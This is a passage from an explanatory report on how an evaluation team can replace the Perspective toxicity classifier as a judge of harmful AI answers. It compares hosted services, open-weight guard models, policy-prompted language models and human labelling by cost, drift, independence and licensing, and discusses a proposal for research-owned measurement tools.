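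Conversion can fail even if the definition stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) used 14,882 judge calls to study what happens when one language-model judge replaces another, and found that newer judges were not consistently stricter or more lenient. It recommends testing both judges on a frozen set of items from the same domain before the new one scores anything important, then choosing a response based on the results. If the scores have only moved up or down together, a correction is enough. If items have changed rank, the team should rescore the old items. If the new judge no longer separates the items, for example because it gives nearly all of them the same score, the team should withhold the comparison.

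A single correction can't work because answers change rank. If answer X fell from 0.7 to 0.3 while answer Y rose from 0.4 to 0.6, no formula that keeps the scores in order can turn the old pair into the new one.

A newer judge is not always better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax's hosted models, on four datasets. Only one step between successive judges gave a robust improvement, the one from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Stronger judges were less biased towards long answers and towards answers in a particular position, but still had both biases.

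*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found, more encouragingly, that judges retrained on newer models' answers did much better on new answers and could replace older judges with minimal loss in performance. This is consistent with the other results because performance here means how often a judge is right, not how often it gives the same verdicts as the old one. Two judges that are each right about 90% of answers can still disagree on as many as 20% of them. Such a replacement may be fine for a filter but make this year's results impossible to compare reliably with last year's.

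Vendors and software makers write for people who run filters. The company Moderation API advertises to Perspective's customers that they can migrate in under an hour. Staff at the forum software maker Discourse recommend moving from its Perspective plugin to its general AI plugin, citing flexibility and lower costs, although Perspective is free. An hour may well be enough to change the code, but someone still has to work out what the new service's scores mean.

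### The archive of Perspective scores

People who never had access to Perspective will still be able to compare a new judge with it. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues sent it 6,162,826 records from 77 public datasets (two of them mirror copies of others) and got scores for 5,897,618. Most failures were in languages Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each scored record includes all six regular attributes and the time of the request, which is the closest available substitute for a version number.

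A researcher who has matched the archived identifiers to the original texts can run the new judge on those texts and see where its results differ from Perspective's. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, with scores from 2026 that can be compared with those from 2020 and 2023. It also includes the material from *Lost in Moderation*, so researchers can still analyze that audit's Perspective results. Nearly a third of the records are comments from Civil Comments, but some datasets come from studies of language models.

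The archive can't score a new answer. If A's developer releases an update in January 2027, nobody will be able to find out how Perspective would have scored it, or how the score of an archived sentence would change if one word were different. Someone could train a classifier on the archived scores to imitate Perspective, and it might do well on newspaper comments. But its scores for an assistant's long explanations would be guesses, and nobody could check them because Perspective would be gone. Hartmann and colleagues want the archive used only as a fixed reference for historical comparison.

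### Four kinds of replacement

The team could move to another hosted service, run a guard model on its own machines, give a general language model a written policy, or have people judge the answers. The costs below are for 20,000 answers of about 1,500 characters each.

| Judge | Cost | Whose definition of harm | What can change | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another hosted service | Free (OpenAI) or about $15 (Azure) | The vendor's | The classifier, whenever the vendor likes | The vendor |
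| Guard model with downloadable weights | Hardware and setup time | The maker's or the team's, depending on the model | The team's own software and policy | The team, although somebody else trained it |
| General language model with a written policy | About $135 | The team's | The model, when a snapshot expires, and the policy | The vendor and the team |
| Human labelling | About $13,300 for every answer, or $1,700 for a sample | The team's | The labellers and their guide | The team |

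#### What each one costs

The moderation endpoint is free, according to OpenAI's *Moderation*. Microsoft charges for Azure AI Content Safety by the text record, which holds up to 1,000 characters, so a 1,500-character answer counts as two. A volunteer on Microsoft's support forum, answering Dziaugys's *Why are Content Safety input tokens so expensive?* (2025), gave the price as $0.38 per 1,000 records. That is about half the launch price of $0.75 given in Zarfati's *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (2023).

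The estimate for the general language model uses GPT-5.4, which Microsoft (2026) offered in March at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It assumes 1,500 input tokens per answer, mostly the policy, and 200 output tokens. A judge that reasons at length could easily cost several times as much, and a small model much less. OpenAI has since released newer models at other prices.

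The figure for people assumes that two labellers each spend a minute on every answer and earn $20 an hour. The sample is the 2,540 labels that the team used to compare A and B. A team needs labels like these to estimate *f* and *m* whichever automated judge it picks. The labels will probably cost far more than the judge, so it is a mistake to choose between judges mainly on price. The team can also reuse the labels to evaluate the next judge.

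#### Whether it measures the right harm

If the team switches to another hosted service, it has to compare the new vendor's categories with its own definition again. It can avoid this by using a judge that applies a written policy. If the team's definition includes dangerous medical advice, for example, the team can add that to the policy, along with examples of what counts.

Some guard models now also accept such a policy. OpenAI released two in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as text-only models that reason from a policy the developer supplies. The smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subtle subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where good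 labels matter more than speed. An evaluation team often meets these conditions, because it can leave the judge running overnight.

A model that accepts a written policy may still apply it incorrectly. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model's accuracy was 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5. A test with several policies is harder than a single question about harm, so A's judge would not necessarily be wrong half the time, but the figures don't justify skipping the human labels. TechInformed adds that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

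Another weakness of using a general language model on a vendor's servers to judge harm is that the vendor may filter what the model reads. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a content filter kept the main judge from scoring 3 of 1,498 items in a set of ordinary prompts and answers. A filter would presumably block more items in a set of harmful answers, especially the worst ones. The team should have people label whatever the judge couldn't score.

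#### What stays fixed

ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". ROOST is a nonprofit that worked with OpenAI on the release. The claim is true of copies already downloaded. Vendor updates won't affect a team that keeps the file, records its hash and runs it on its own machines with the same software and settings.

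Fixed weights stop this kind of drift, but they keep every bias they started with and grow out of date as language changes. If the judge reads a policy, its scores also depend on how that policy is worded. *Who Drifted* gave the same model two sets of instructions to imitate a vendor that silently alters its scoring policy. The stricter set told the judge to keep the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when unsure. A team can cause the same kind of shift by accident. For example, if someone adds "even if the user accepts the risk" to the rule against dangerous advice, the judge may start marking tips for climbing without a rope as harmful.

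The policy therefore needs a version number, and the team should rerun the reference set whenever the policy or the model changes. The team should keep the policy text in its own files. OpenAI let customers store reusable prompts in its dashboard, but scheduled that feature to close on 30 November 2026. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which OpenAI prepared with ROOST, gives advice on writing a policy and choosing its length.

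#### Independence and licences

A team that downloads a model no longer depends on the vendor's schedule, but the vendor's training choices still affect the model's judgments. If B belongs to OpenAI, a judge that OpenAI trained is a poor choice for the only judge, even on the team's own hardware. Maginative reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST, so ROOST doesn't remove this concern. Human labels are the most independent of the four options, provided that the labellers don't work for either developer.

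The licence matters as well. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy. Apache 2.0 is a common open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model, and it doesn't forbid publishing test results. The archived Perspective scores have a CC BY 4.0 licence, so anyone may reuse them with credit, but each underlying dataset keeps its own terms. Before moving to a hosted service, the team should check the contract for limits on publishing tests of the service and on using its verdicts to train another classifier. The second limit matters if the team hopes to build its own judge from the old one's scores.

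### Should researchers own their instruments?

Hartmann and colleagues argue that a research field should build and govern the measuring tools it depends on. They draw ten requirements from Perspective's failures, the first five technical and the other five about governance.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version of the model, data and metric behind each result |
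| Validity | A stated construct, and the conditions under which it applies |
| Contextuality | Input on who is speaking, who is the target and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree, not the model's confidence |
| Multilinguality | Separate test results for every language |
| Independence | Open-source tools outside any company's control, which never both label training data and grade the resulting models |
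| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling instructions |
| Legitimacy | A definition worked out with affected communities, with their disagreements on record |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with published findings and repairs |
| Sustainability | Enough funders that no single one can end the service by leaving |

Hartmann and colleagues say that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. They criticize OpenAI's endpoint for its fixed categories and its alias. They consider Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma an improvement because both take the definition from a written prompt, but nobody versions those prompts carefully.

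That verdict applies to tools used as supplied. A team can do much to make its results reproducible on its own by storing the weights, numbering its policy and publishing both, and whoever defines the harm always has to work to establish validity. Some of the other requirements are easier to meet for AI assistants than for social media. A tool needs personal data about the people involved to judge a tweet in context, and Hartmann and colleagues name privacy as one of two main obstacles. Judging A's answer mostly requires the prompt, which the team may have written.

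The second obstacle is money, because research grants run out long before a classifier stops needing maintenance. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what their proposal would cost, and they haven't built or tested a successor. There is a precedent in Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began inside Meta and moved in 2022 to MLCommons, a nonprofit with members from industry and universities. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release its models and labelling guidelines, and to either fund a successor or hand the project to a group that can maintain it. They also want three scholarly associations, the ACL, ACM and ICA, to set up a permanent working group with its own funding.

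The first argument for hosted services is that Perspective was free and ran on a scale far beyond what a university group could manage. Vendors also pay for upkeep. OpenAI, for example, replaced its older moderation model with a new one and still charged nothing. Academic ownership doesn't guarantee a better classifier. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective did very poorly at detecting hate speech in real-world tests but still beat the academic models.

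A shared service also reduces how much abuse people have to read. Jigsaw reported that Cofina, a Portuguese media company, cut its need for human moderation by 60% with Perspective, though this is a vendor's figure for newspaper comments. Crowd workers had to read and label abuse to create the classifier, but sharing it saves every laboratory from paying people to label the same kind of material again. Evaluators still have to read some answers, but reading 2,540 is much better than reading 20,000.

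Comparability is the weakest of these arguments. Perspective gave researchers a common measure, but Jigsaw changed it by retraining the model without telling them, as the rescoring of HELM showed, and from January nobody will be able to use it. A vendor could fix most of this without giving up ownership by offering dated versions, publishing a log of changes and releasing the weights when it closes a service. A research consortium that retrained its classifier without telling anyone would cause the same problem.

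For a company that filters its own product, few options are better than a free service that someone else maintains. But Hartmann and colleagues have the stronger argument about published comparisons between models, because other people need to be able to check those years later. Until a shared instrument exists, they advise new projects to use human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight models alongside them, and to publish the settings and instructions of any language model used as a judge. A single team can follow this advice without waiting for a consortium.
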